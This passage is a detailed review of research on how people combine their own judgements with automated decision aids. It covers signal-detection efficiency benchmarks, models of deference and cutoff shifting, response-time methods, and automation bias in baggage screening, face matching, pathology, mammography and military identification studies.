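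The three baggage experiments varied when the aid gave its answer relative to the image, how sure participants were about what the target would look like, and how many of the bags contained a knife. Performance was similar throughout, so the poor result does not seem to depend on showing the aid's answer before the image or on a particular proportion of bags containing knives.

It is less clear why people did worse with bags than with dots. One possible reason is that nothing is hidden in the dot task, whereas a screener can overlook a knife in a bag and may then take not finding it as strong evidence that the aid is wrong. The aid's text message could not show them where to look again.

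Similar losses occur when people compare faces. In one-to-one face matching, a person decides whether a passport or driving licence shows the person presenting it. This is hard when the face is unfamiliar, and Carragher and Hancock (2022) cite error rates of 10 to 20% with good images and above 30% when the images vary as they do in practice. They ran five preregistered experiments in which people did this task with the help of a simulated face recognition system. The aided participants were consistently less accurate than the system alone.

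Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed the data from those five experiments and compared them with the predictions of the combination rules. Performance was again closest to the predictions of the least efficient rules. The researchers who ran the experiments had not designed them for benchmarking, so the result is good evidence that the shortfall is not limited to the dot task or to one laboratory's way of running it. A designer who wants a cautious forecast for a realistic visual task should probably use the coin-flip rule and treat probability matching as the optimistic case.

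All of these comparisons assume that the person and the aid make their errors independently. People may discount an independent aid because they are used to advisers who make the same errors they do. In an experiment with a numerical detection task, some participants worked with an aid whose observations correlated with their own, and others with an aid whose observations did not. Correlation made no difference to how efficiently they used the aid.

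People seem to make better use of each other than of automated aids. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reports that people working with an aid whose d' was 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. The aid gave an estimate of its certainty with each answer, so the difference can't be entirely due to people being able to tell each other how sure they are. Part of it may arise because two people are often about equally good at a task, in which case it is best to weight their judgments equally and neither has to work out whom to trust more. A person with a much better aid needs to give the aid's judgments more weight than their own.

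NIST, the US standards agency, reports that professional forensic face examiners perform best when their partner is a computer rather than another person. This does not contradict McCarley's result, because a very accurate computer raises a pair's best possible performance so much that the pair can fall far short of it and still beat two people who come close to theirs.

### Better aids and harder tasks

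Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that people waste a larger share of the benefit an aid offers when the aid is more reliable. Bartlett's thesis had described the same pattern for aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability. The 60% aid did not improve people's performance, but even perfect use of it would raise a person with a d' of 2 only from 84.1% to 84.6% correct. Perfect use of the 96% aid would bring the same person to 96.6%, so there was far more benefit to waste.

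The newest study of the question, *Leaving money on the table* (online November 2025, in print June 2026), varied both the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Its 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, each at one level of difficulty and one level of aid reliability. The researchers compared aided performance with the optimal contingent cutoff.

They expected efficiency to fall as the aid improved and as the task became harder, because a person should rely on the aid more in both cases. For someone with a d' of 2, the best cutoffs lie 0.87 to either side of neutral with an unbiased 85% reliable aid, and 1.59 to either side with a 96% reliable one. If a harder task lowers the person's d' to 1, both distances double, to 1.73 and 3.18. At 3.18, the person should almost never overrule the aid.

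As predicted, aided performance was generally below the best possible, and it fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was most difficult. *Leaving money on the table* attributes these losses in accuracy, which were substantial, to people not increasing their dependence on the aid enough when the aid is better or the task is harder.

A calculation shows how such a failure could produce this pattern. Suppose a person moves their cutoff by 0.6 to favor the aid's answer, regardless of the aid or the task. Their d' is 2 on the easy task and 1 on the hard one, half of the trials contain a target, and the aid is unbiased. The table compares this person's share of correct answers with that of someone who uses the aid perfectly.

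| Aid's reliability | Easy task, best use | Easy task, fixed shift | Hard task, best use | Hard task, fixed shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 84.1% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 60% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| 85% | 90.7% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 80.4% |
| 96% | 96.6% | 93.4% | 96.0% | 84.8% |

A shift of 0.6 is nearly right for the 85% aid on the easy task, where it leaves accuracy about half a percentage point below the best possible. On the hard task with the 96% aid, the same shift leaves accuracy 11 points below the best possible and almost quadruples the number of errors. The person might never suspect this, because they are right far more often than they would be alone and more often than they were with the weaker aid.

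The observed losses were greater on harder tasks, which fits a roughly constant shift better than one that is always a fixed proportion of the best shift. Someone who always made half of the best shift, for example, would lose between one and three percentage points with the 85% and 96% aids, and would lose least with the 96% aid on the hard task.

Real users are probably less rigid than the person in the table. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, treats it as well established that an aid's reliability affects how much people comply with its alarms. People notice that one aid is better than another, but they seem to adjust too little.

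The newest study's design may have made it harder for people to adjust to an aid than it is at work. Each participant used only one aid at one level of difficulty, so nobody could compare a good aid with a poor one. A screener whose airport replaces an old machine with a much better one might notice the difference and rely on the new machine more, or might keep the habits they formed with the old one. An experiment in which the same people changed aids partway through would help settle this.

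Airports have improved the aid and made the task harder at the same time. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger explain in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* that several countries have introduced software that detects explosives so that passengers can leave laptops and other devices in their cabin bags. Leaving devices in bags speeds up the checkpoint but makes the images harder to judge. If the laboratory results apply, screeners in these conditions will benefit less from the software than its accuracy would allow.

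A more accurate aid may improve performance less than its buyer hopes. On the hard task in the table, replacing the 85% aid with the 96% aid could raise accuracy by more than ten points, but the person with the fixed shift gains only about four. A buyer who tests the two aids without their users would not discover this shortfall.

### Objections to the experiments

Many of the participants in these experiments were young adults recruited at a university, and professionals might use aids better. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* provides some evidence by comparing certified airport screeners with novices. The average d' was 2.31 for the screeners and 1.32 for the novices. An aid significantly improved the novices' detection but had no detectable effect on the screeners'.

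This does not prove that the screeners used the aid badly, since they would have been right to mostly ignore an aid much less sensitive than themselves. The difference between the two groups' gains also fell just short of statistical significance. But the result does not support the idea that experience makes people better at using aids, because the most experienced people in this experiment gained the least from the aid.

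The sessions also lasted only 45 minutes, and months of daily use might change how people treat an aid. But the volunteers in the dot experiments had one advantage for learning that most professionals lack. They found out after every trial whether they had been right. A screener who clears a bag with a bomb in it may find out only if the bomb goes off.

The volunteers may have had little motivation to use the aid efficiently. In the third dot experiment, each received 10 Australian dollars regardless of the points they scored. The instructions also told them to use their own best judgement, and some may have thought the experimenters did not want them to copy the aid. Bartlett and McCarley accept that stronger incentives or different feedback might lead people to use the aid more efficiently.

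Another doubt concerns the simulated aids. An aid that draws its answers from a random number generator can be wrong about an image that is plainly orange, and a few such errors might make people trust it less than its overall accuracy warrants. However, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) notes that real face recognition systems also make some errors that are obvious to humans. Simulation is hard to avoid in this research, because the benchmark requires an exact figure for the aid's sensitivity and, in most studies, errors that are independent of the user's.

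The aid in the dot experiments was also unbiased, while real aids are often biased towards "yes". Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, includes a simulated baggage task with a 95% reliable aid that was biased towards either "yes" or "no". Contrary to earlier findings, the aid's false alarms did not measurably harm people's performance more than its misses did.

Bartlett and McCarley's volunteers fell short of the optimal standard and also did worse than several rules that take almost no calculation. The most basic objection to the optimal standard is that it is unfair, because nobody can calculate optimal weights in their head on every trial. Bartlett and McCarley agree that falling short of it is unsurprising.

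The simplest strategy is to copy the aid. To see that this was a good idea, the volunteers only had to know that the aid was more accurate than they were. The instructions stated the aid's reliability, and the feedback on the unaided trials showed them how often they were wrong.

For the experiments with ratings, Bartlett and McCarley suggest a rule that is nearly as simple. A person who disagrees with the aid accepts its answer if its rating is high and overrules it otherwise. A volunteer with a d' of 2 could have accepted the aid's answer whenever the rating was above 0.5 and judged the rest, about 14% of trials, themselves. That volunteer would have been right about 95.6% of the time and made fewer than half as many errors as the actual volunteers did. The exact threshold hardly matters, because any value between 0.1 and 1 gives at least 94% correct.

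Bartlett and McCarley think people may have ignored the ratings to avoid the effort of reading and remembering a number on every trial. That is a plausible reason for ignoring the ratings, but it doesn't explain why people did worse than the aid alone, since copying the aid's answers would have taken less effort.

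## Which strategies produce the shortfall

A low joint d' shows that people are using an aid badly but not how, because very different habits can produce the same score. In the earlier example, a person has a d' of 2 and an unbiased aid has a d' of 3. One user lowers their cutoff by 0.35 after a "yes" from the aid and raises it by 0.35 after a "no", which is about a quarter of the best shift. Another never moves their cutoff, but copies the aid on a random 64% of trials and ignores it on the rest. Both are right on 90.0% of trials, with a joint d' of about 2.6.

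The two users behave very differently when the aid is wrong. When the aid raises a false alarm, the user who shifts the cutoff agrees with it 26% of the time, and the user who copies at random agrees 70% of the time. This difference barely shows in their overall scores because the aid is seldom wrong.

Researchers have often inferred a strategy from the cutoffs instead, by calculating c separately for trials on which the aid answered "yes" and trials on which it answered "no". In several studies, c moved toward the aid's answer, but by less than it should, and the researchers took this as evidence for a contingent cutoff strategy. As Bartlett and McCarley point out, any tendency to agree with the aid produces the same pattern. The user who copies at random never moves the cutoff, but would have a c of about −1.05 after a "yes", which looks like a shift three times as large as the one the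 other user really makes.

The separate cutoffs can still rule out some strategies. In the dot experiments, the volunteers' joint d' was close to what probability matching predicts, the rule of siding with the aid as often as it is correct. But people following that rule would almost always agree with a 93% reliable aid, and their apparent cutoffs would be far more extreme than the volunteers', by 1.38 after a "yes" and 1.33 after a "no". The coin flip rule predicted the cutoffs better, with errors of 0.23 and 0.21, but its predicted d' was too low. None of the seven fixed rules matched both the d' and the cutoffs.

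### Three accounts

The most common explanation is a sluggish contingent cutoff. The person uses the aid's answer on every trial and moves their cutoff in the right direction, but not far enough. On this account, their only mistake is giving the aid too little weight, so they could eliminate the shortfall and reach 94.9% in the example by making larger shifts.

Under discrete deference, the person adopts the aid's answer on some trials and relies only on their own judgment on the others, never combining the two. The joint hit and false alarm rates are weighted averages of the aid's and the person's, as under probability matching, but the weight on the aid, q, can be any share of trials. The coin flip rule is the case where q is 0.5. If the aid is more accurate than the person, deferring more often raises accuracy, but never above 93.3%, the accuracy of copying the aid on every trial (q =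 1).

A third account combines the other two. The person chooses at random on each trial between shifting their cutoff and using discrete deference. If m is the share of trials on which they shift the cutoff:

joint hit rate = m × hit rate with shifted cutoffs + (1 − m) × hit rate with deference

Such a person wastes information by shifting their cutoff too little when they shift it, and by deferring to the aid or ignoring it without regard to how clear the case is.

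### How strong evidence separates them

Sluggish cutoffs and discrete deference lead to different predictions about when a person overrules the aid. Someone with a shifted cutoff overrules it whenever their own evidence is strong enough, so they should do so more often when the target is obviously present or absent. If people instead defer at random, they should do so equally often in obvious and doubtful cases.

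Suppose the aid wrongly labels a blue image "orange". The table shows how often each of the two users above would overrule it, depending on how blue the image looks. It also includes a user who switches between the two strategies at random, using each on half of the trials. Each user's average evidence is −0.5 for the faintly blue image, −1 for the ordinary one and −2 for the plainly blue one.

| Image | Shifts cutoff by 0.35 | Defers on 64% of trials | Half of each |
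|---|---|---|---|
| Faintly blue | 56% | 25% | 40% |
| Ordinary | 74% | 30% | 52% |
| Plainly blue | 95% | 35% | 65% |

If the image were bluer still, the user who shifts the cutoff would overrule the aid almost every time. The user who defers at random would overrule it on at most 36% of trials, however blue the image was, because they wouldn't use their own evidence on the other 64%. The mixed user would overrule it more often as the evidence got stronger, but the rate would level off at 68%. An experimenter could therefore vary the strength of the images and check whether the rate rises and whether it levels off. The dot experiments could not test this because all their images had the same 52 to 48 mix.

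A rise alone would not prove that people use a cutoff, because posterior probability matching would also produce one. A person using this strategy works out how likely each answer is to be correct on that trial, then chooses at random in those proportions. If "blue" has a 70% chance of being correct, they answer "blue" 70% of the time. They would overrule the aid more often when their evidence was strong, but their answers would still be partly random.

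Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, tested for probability matching by showing people the same trials twice. Three practised observers judged the order of a light and a dark disk in visual noise, in 33 blocks of 300 trials. In each block, 50 trials exactly repeated the 50 before them. A person with a fixed cutoff answers differently the second time only because of noise in their own perception, while a person who matches probabilities also changes answers by chance. The practised observers were more consistent than matching would allow. Murray and colleagues found some evidence of the same in a larger group of beginners, but they leave open the possibility that beginners match probabilities.

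These observers worked without an aid, but the method would also suit aided decisions. Suppose an experimenter showed each image twice, with the same answer from the aid both times. If perception were free of noise, a user with shifted cutoffs would always repeat their answer, while a user who deferred to the aid on a random 64% of trials would repeat it only 54% of the time when their own judgement differed from the aid's.

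### The 2017 model fits

Bartlett and McCarley fitted four models to the yes-no answers from their dot experiments. The first had a separate cutoff for each answer from the aid, so it could represent either ideal or sluggish shifts in that cutoff. The second was discrete deference, with a deference rate that could vary from person to person. In the third, the better detector decides. In the fourth, the answer is "absent" only if both the volunteer and the aid judge it so. All four models included an estimate of each volunteer's sensitivity and assumed it was the same with and without the aid.

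The researchers compared the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC), a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better, and a difference of 3 to 7 points counts as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring model.

| Model | DIC |
|---|---|
| Discrete deference, spread of rates fixed | 2374 |
| Contingent cutoff | 2375 |
| Discrete deference, spread of rates estimated | 2377 |
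| Better detector decides | 2652 |
| "Absent" only if both say so | 4120 |

The contingent cutoff and discrete deference models clearly outperformed the other two, but their results were too close to show which was better. Discrete deference was slightly behind at first, and moved slightly ahead only after the researchers fixed one of its settings at a value they had already seen the data supported.

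In the contingent cutoff model, the average cutoff was −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid (95% interval −0.70 to −0.39) and +0.60 after a "no" (0.45 to 0.76). The best cutoffs would have been −1.19 and +1.19, so the volunteers made about half of the best shift on average. A person with a d' of 2 has to make at least 54% of the best shift to beat this aid, which is consistent with the volunteers doing worse than the aid alone. However, someone with a d' of 2 who made half of the best shift would be right on 93.0% of trials, and the volunteers scored only about 90%. The difference may be due to variation among the volunteers, some of whom probably shifted much less than others.

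In the deference model, the estimated rates of deference were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a volunteer was as likely to defer on 10% of trials as on 50% or 90%. The typical rate was estimated at 0.50, but the interval around it ran from 0.01 to 0.96.

Bartlett and McCarley tentatively prefer the sluggish cutoff model. The deference model implies that people share no common tendency in how much they depend on an aid, which they think is unlikely. Under the cutoff model, people consistently shifted their cutoffs too little, as they also do in tasks without an aid.

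This argument is reasonable but weak. The narrow intervals around the cutoffs describe the average volunteer, and people could differ widely even if the average shift is too small. It is also not obvious that rates of deference should cluster, since some volunteers could have taken the instruction to use their own best judgement as advice to follow the aid often, and others as advice to follow it seldom.

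### Evidence for a mixture

A change in difficulty can distinguish two strategies that look the same in a single task. Suppose a harder task lowers the person's d' from 2 to 1, but the two users from the start of this section keep their habits. The user who shifts the cutoff by 0.35 now scores 78.6%, and the user who defers on 64% of trials scores 84.6%. Random deference loses less accuracy because most answers still come from the aid, which is as accurate as before.

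This works only if habits stay the same. If the user who shifts always makes about a quarter of the best shift, the shift grows from 0.35 to 0.70 on the harder task, and the user scores 85.4%, close to the score of the user who defers. Researchers therefore have to compare the strategies with people's detailed pattern of answers as well as their overall accuracy at each level of difficulty.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, used difficulty in this way to test the sluggish cutoff account. In two experiments, participants saw numerical readings and decided whether they came from a signal or from noise. The readings varied by chance, so a single reading could mislead, as a single dot image could. The average readings for signal and noise differed between groups, which made the task easier for some groups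 than for others. Numbers suit this test better than images because the experimenter knows exactly how strongly each reading favours one answer.

Tikhomirov and colleagues then fitted the contingent cutoff, discrete deference and mixture models to the data. The mixture model fitted best, and they concluded that people use detection aids inefficiently in more than one way.

This is the best available evidence on strategy because it directly compares all three accounts. It also helps explain why the 2017 fits were so close. If people both shift their cutoffs and defer at random, each simple model captures part of what they do, so neither fits clearly better than the other.

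However, the mixture model includes the other two as special cases, in which m is 1 or 0, so it can always fit the data at least as closely as they can. Its better fit is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds what the extra flexibility alone would produce. The model also treats the choice between strategies as random, but it may only look random because nobody yet knows what triggers it. For example, a person might defer to the aid when tired or distracted and weigh the evidence properly when alert, which would look like chance to an experimenter who did not measure alertness.

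If the mixture account is right, persuading people to trust a good aid more would fix only part of the problem. Shifting their cutoffs further would help on trials where they weigh both sources. On trials where they either defer to the aid or ignore it, they would also need to base that choice on how clear the case is.

### What response times add

Accuracy shows only the end of a decision, so some researchers study how long decisions take. Many of them use systems factorial technology, a set of methods for inferring from response times how people process several sources of information. One of its measures, the capacity coefficient, compares the speed of decisions with and without an aid:

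C(t) = ln(share of unaided responses made by time t) / ln(share of aided responses made by time t)

If half of the unaided responses and 60% of the aided ones have arrived after 600 milliseconds, C is 0.69 / 0.51, or about 1.36. A value above 1 means the aid speeds people up, a value below 1 means it slows them down, and a value of 1, known as unlimited capacity, means it makes no difference. Unlike a comparison of average times, C covers the whole range of fast and slow responses.

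Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, used the coefficient in a task with four shapes, ranging from an ellipse to a near-circle. Thirty-six students in Taiwan sorted the shapes into two categories, and the two middle shapes were hard to classify. Each student completed 400 trials without an aid, 400 with an aid that was right 82% of the time and 400 with one that was right 50% of the time. Each aid had its own cartoon figure, which appeared above the shape and showed the aid's suggestion.

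When the aid's suggestion was correct, C was generally about 1, so even good advice did not make the students' decisions more efficient by this measure. The 50% aid made them slower than when they worked alone, although its suggestions were no better than chance and they would have lost nothing by ignoring them. The 82% aid did not significantly change their average speed.

The students also took longer when the aid was wrong than when it was right, which might suggest, but doesn't prove, that they weighed its suggestion against what they saw. The same delay could occur if they used only the suggestion on some trials and only the shape on others. They could then answer correctly after a wrong suggestion only by judging the shape, which may take longer than reading the suggestion.

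In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed aids of three reliability levels. Performance then depended less on an aid's reliability and more on whether its suggestion on that trial was correct. The students presumably found it harder to learn how good each aid was when the aid kept changing.

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who were right less than half the time on hard shapes when the 82% aid misled them, on the grounds that they had not engaged with the task. But a student who used the aid perfectly would also fail this test if they could classify fewer than about 81% of the hard shapes correctly without it. The exclusion may therefore have removed some people who relied heavily on the aid for good reason, which makes the experiment less informative about deference.

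Capacity is also a different kind of efficiency from the one based on d', because it is calculated from response times. In *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett had people make quick judgements with several displays, at different levels of difficulty and prevalence. Measured by capacity, people were less efficient with the aid than without it, but their sensitivity improved. Such an aid could be valuable in a hospital, where a better answer is usually worth a short delay. The effect of each display also depended heavily on whether people had used it before or after the others, possibly because they carried over a strategy learned with the first one.

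The survivor interaction contrast is designed to show whether people use one source of information or two on a single trial. The experimenter makes each source either quick or slow to process, which gives four combinations, and records the share of responses not yet made at each moment. The contrast shows whether the effect of slowing both sources differs from the sum of the effects of slowing each one alone.

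If a person uses only one source per trial, slowing the aid delays only the trials on which they use it, and slowing the image delays only the others. The two delays add up, so the contrast is zero at every moment. If the person waits for both sources, or processes both at once and answers when either is ready, the delays interact and the contrast departs from zero.

Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, applied this method to quick judgements of length made with a reliable but imperfect aid. In every condition, the response times fitted a process in which people consider one source at a time and answer as soon as they finish with the first. This suggests that they used a single source. But a logistic regression on people's choices suggested that both the aid's answer and the length itself affected those choices.

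The two results are compatible because the response times concern processing within single trials, while the regression pools all trials. A person who relies on the aid for some judgements and on their own eyes for others uses only one source each time, but both sources help predict their choices over the session. Kneeland and Houpt therefore suggest that people may alternate between the two. Alternating is close to discrete deference and hard to reconcile with a contingent cutoff, which requires people to use both sources on every trial.

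Time pressure may have produced the alternation. People who must answer quickly have good reason to stop after one source, whereas the volunteers in the dot experiments could look at each image for as long as they liked. A contrast of zero is also a null result, and a small interaction could go undetected in variable data. The result adds support to the idea that people sometimes defer outright, but it does not show that they never combine the two sources when they have time.

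### Why people give aids too little weight

Saving effort could explain why people use one source per trial instead of two, but it can't easily explain why they give a good aid too little weight, since copying the aid would take even less effort. Research that Zhang and colleagues review suggests that people rely on aids more under time pressure, though they may still not rely on them enough. In an experiment by Rieger and Manzey, an aid offset some of the harm done by time pressure, but people using it still performed worse than the aid would have alone.

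A more general explanation is that people are reluctant to move their cutoffs far enough, whatever the reason for moving them. When targets become rarer, or one kind of error becomes more serious, people in ordinary detection tasks adjust in the right direction but too little. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for a cutoff expressed as a ratio of likelihoods. An aid's answer changes the odds of a target on one trial much as a change in prevalence does over many trials, so we would expect people to adjust too little to the aid as well. This would also fit the finding in *Leaving money on the table* that people do not increase their dependence on the aid enough when it improves or the task gets harder.

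Sluggish beta is well documented, but the term describes people's behaviour more than it explains it. The tendency also seems possible to reduce. In *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024) gave people a task modelled on identifying military contacts, in which they had to combine several cues and adjust to how common each type of contact was. A decision aid improved both how people combined the cues and where they placed the cutoff.

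People may also shift their cutoffs too little because they misjudge the aid's reliability or their own sensitivity. They will then choose the wrong cutoff even if they reason perfectly. The estimates from the dot experiments show how large the error would have to be. Best cutoffs of −1.19 and +1.19 correspond to a volunteer with a d' of about 2.2. For that volunteer, the cutoffs of −0.54 and +0.60 would have been ideal if the aid had been right about 78% of the time instead of 93%.

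Errors of this size are plausible. In the NASA flight simulation, students estimated the accuracy of a 94% reliable aid at about 82%. Telling people an aid's reliability does not always prevent such errors. In a study by Barg-Walkow and Rogers, which Zhang and colleagues describe, people used an aid that was right 75% of the time after being told it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Those told 60% underestimated its reliability, and so did those told the correct figure of 75%. Those told 90% gave more accurate estimates.

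Overconfidence would have the same effect, because someone who overrates their own judgement gives the aid too little weight. But overconfidence alone would have to be extreme to explain the observed cutoffs. Volunteers with a correct belief about the aid would have had to think that they were right on about 99% of trials without it. They were actually right on about 84%, and they had feedback after every trial. Smaller errors about both the aid's accuracy and their own would be enough, since someone who thought that the aid was right 82% of the time and that they were right 91% of the time would choose roughly the same cutoffs.

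Other evidence also suggests that confidence matters. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Kantowitz and colleagues in which people were more likely to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the system, particularly in familiar settings. De Vries and colleagues found that the gap between trust and self-confidence strongly predicted whether people did a task themselves or left it to the automation, and that people were biased towards trusting themselves. General overconfidence should also make people discount each other's advice, but McCarley found that pairs of people worked together much more efficiently than people and aids did. Some of the problem is therefore probably specific to aids, unless partners of similar ability are just easier to work with.

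People might underrate aids in particular partly because they expect machines to be perfect, so a few errors lower their opinion of the aid more than they should. Errors on easy cases seem to reduce trust the most, because users notice them and may conclude that an aid that fails on something obvious can't be trusted on anything harder. This could lead to serious mistakes if the aid is still much better than the person on difficult cases.

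There is stronger evidence that an aid's errors change people's opinions of it than that those changes affect performance. In a simulated X-ray task, Pop and colleagues varied an aid's reliability partway through. People adjusted their estimates of it, and those who had expected the most from the aid reacted most strongly. But Merritt and colleagues found no evidence that changes in people's trust or perceived reliability predicted how well they did the task or how many of the aid's failures they caught. Kneeland and Houpt exposed some participants to failures during training and offered incentives for good performance, but response times suggested the same one-source strategy in all conditions.

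Finally, people may simply not know how accurate they are, even if they don't generally overrate themselves. They would then have trouble telling when a task had become hard enough to justify more help. Schwark and colleagues found that people searching for targets used an aid more when the task was labelled "difficult", whether or not it was. When the label came with higher rewards, they relied more on themselves. Their use of the aid depended on what they had heard about the task and how important it seemed, not only on how well they were doing.

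Telling people how accurate they and the aid are would help if wrong beliefs about accuracy are the main cause of the shortfall, but not if people are reluctant to move their cutoffs whatever they believe. An experiment could separate the two causes by asking participants to estimate both accuracies and calculating the best shift given those estimates. If participants shifted their cutoffs by that amount, wrong beliefs would explain the shortfall, but if they shifted less, they would be failing to act on their beliefs.

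## Automation bias: following an aid when it is wrong

People seem to perform worse than they could with good aids mostly because they give the aids too little weight, yet researchers who study automation bias warn that people rely on aids too much. Much of this conflict comes from how researchers define and count automation bias.

### Separating automation bias from similar behaviour

A radiologist who misses a tumour because the software did not mark it makes an omission error, and a screener who opens a harmless bag because the software put a red frame on it makes a commission error. The aid caused the error only if the person would have been right without it. Someone with a sensitivity (d') of 2 and a neutral cutoff misses 16% of targets unaided, so when the person and the aid both miss a target, the aid did not necessarily cause the person's miss.

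Complacency means checking too little, which causes no extra errors while the aid is right. Even someone who checks every case carefully can give the aid too much weight afterwards. In a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as distinct. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both by how people allocate their attention.

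Anchoring is the tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen, even if the number is irrelevant. If an aid reports 40% tumour cells, a pathologist who would otherwise have estimated 20% may estimate 30%. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either alone.

Justified reliance means following an aid as often as its accuracy, the person's own accuracy and the consequences of errors warrant. It includes following some wrong advice, because the person doesn't know which advice is wrong. Many researchers use a stricter standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, only a person who can always tell correct advice from incorrect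 advice relies on an aid appropriately. The definitions are reasonable for classifying outcomes, but not for judging whether the person made a sensible decision with the information they had.

### Two measures and their limits

The most direct measure of automation bias is the error rate on trials where the aid is wrong. This rate covers both omission and commission errors. Researchers need to compare it with unaided performance on the same cases, because if an aid fails mostly on difficult images, people will make many errors on those images with or without it.

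The other measure counts how often people switch from a correct answer to a wrong one that matches the aid's advice. They answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. Medical researchers call such a switch accepting a negative consultation. The measure shows the effect of advice on a particular decision, but it can't reveal a failure to look, because people have already examined the case before seeing the advice. Committing to an answer first may also make them more reluctant to change it.

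Knowing that someone changed their answer to match an aid's doesn't explain why they did. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of mammogram readings, radiology residents gave different reasons for changing their ratings. Sometimes the AI had pointed out a finding they had overlooked. Only their other reason, that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, suggests automation bias.

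The result can also depend on which decision the researcher counts. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents with misleading AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A study that scored only the categories would have missed these errors.

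Rates from different studies are often hard to compare because they have different denominators. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and became less accurate in 12 of 5,264 observations. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong, the only ones where this error was possible. The 0.2% rate measures how much harm the aid did overall, while the 10% rate is a better measure of how the pathologists treated its mistakes.

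### Pathologists and cadets

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images with the help of a working AI system. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

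Such estimates help determine whether a sample has enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of a 25% threshold as the true value. Of the 560 aided estimates, 38 (about 7%) changed from correct to wrong in agreement with the AI, and 29 changed from wrong to correct in agreement with it. Yet the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

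The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert had been right. However, quick visual estimates vary, and some would have crossed the threshold on a second reading without any aid. A control group that read the images twice unaided would have shown how many of the 38 changes were due to the AI.

Time pressure did not make these changes more common, with 19 in each condition, but they were further from the truth when time was short, by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues also examined anchoring. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

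weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (aid's estimate − first estimate)

A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Using a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found a weight of 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one.

They interpret the 0.44 as a moderate anchoring effect, but a weight that size isn't obviously too high. As they note, a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for good, independent advice, and people usually give advice only about 0.3. Part of the 0.44 might have appeared even if the experts had never seen the AI's estimates, since those estimates and the experts' second readings both tend to follow the true percentage. The experts moved less toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, which suggests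 that they recognised some of the bad advice.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

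In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer the AI recommended in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. In trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2% and 8.3% after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

The public's trust in the AI may have been reasonable, because they could hardly do the task themselves. They had been right on only 52% of the practice trials, barely better than guessing, while the cadets had been right on 77%. The adjustment should partly account for this difference in ability, but five practice trials are a rough measure.

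The two groups' responses to the description of the source are better evidence. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched in 11.7% and 11.4%, so they paid almost no attention to the description. Training may explain why the cadets responded more to it, but West Point also selects its students, and the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the public.

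Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure may overstate disuse. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so participants would have had to reject it about nine times out of ten. The number of trials suggests that the count includes those on which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a participant who was already right and kept the same answer would count as having rejected the advice.

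### Clinicians given wrong advice

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

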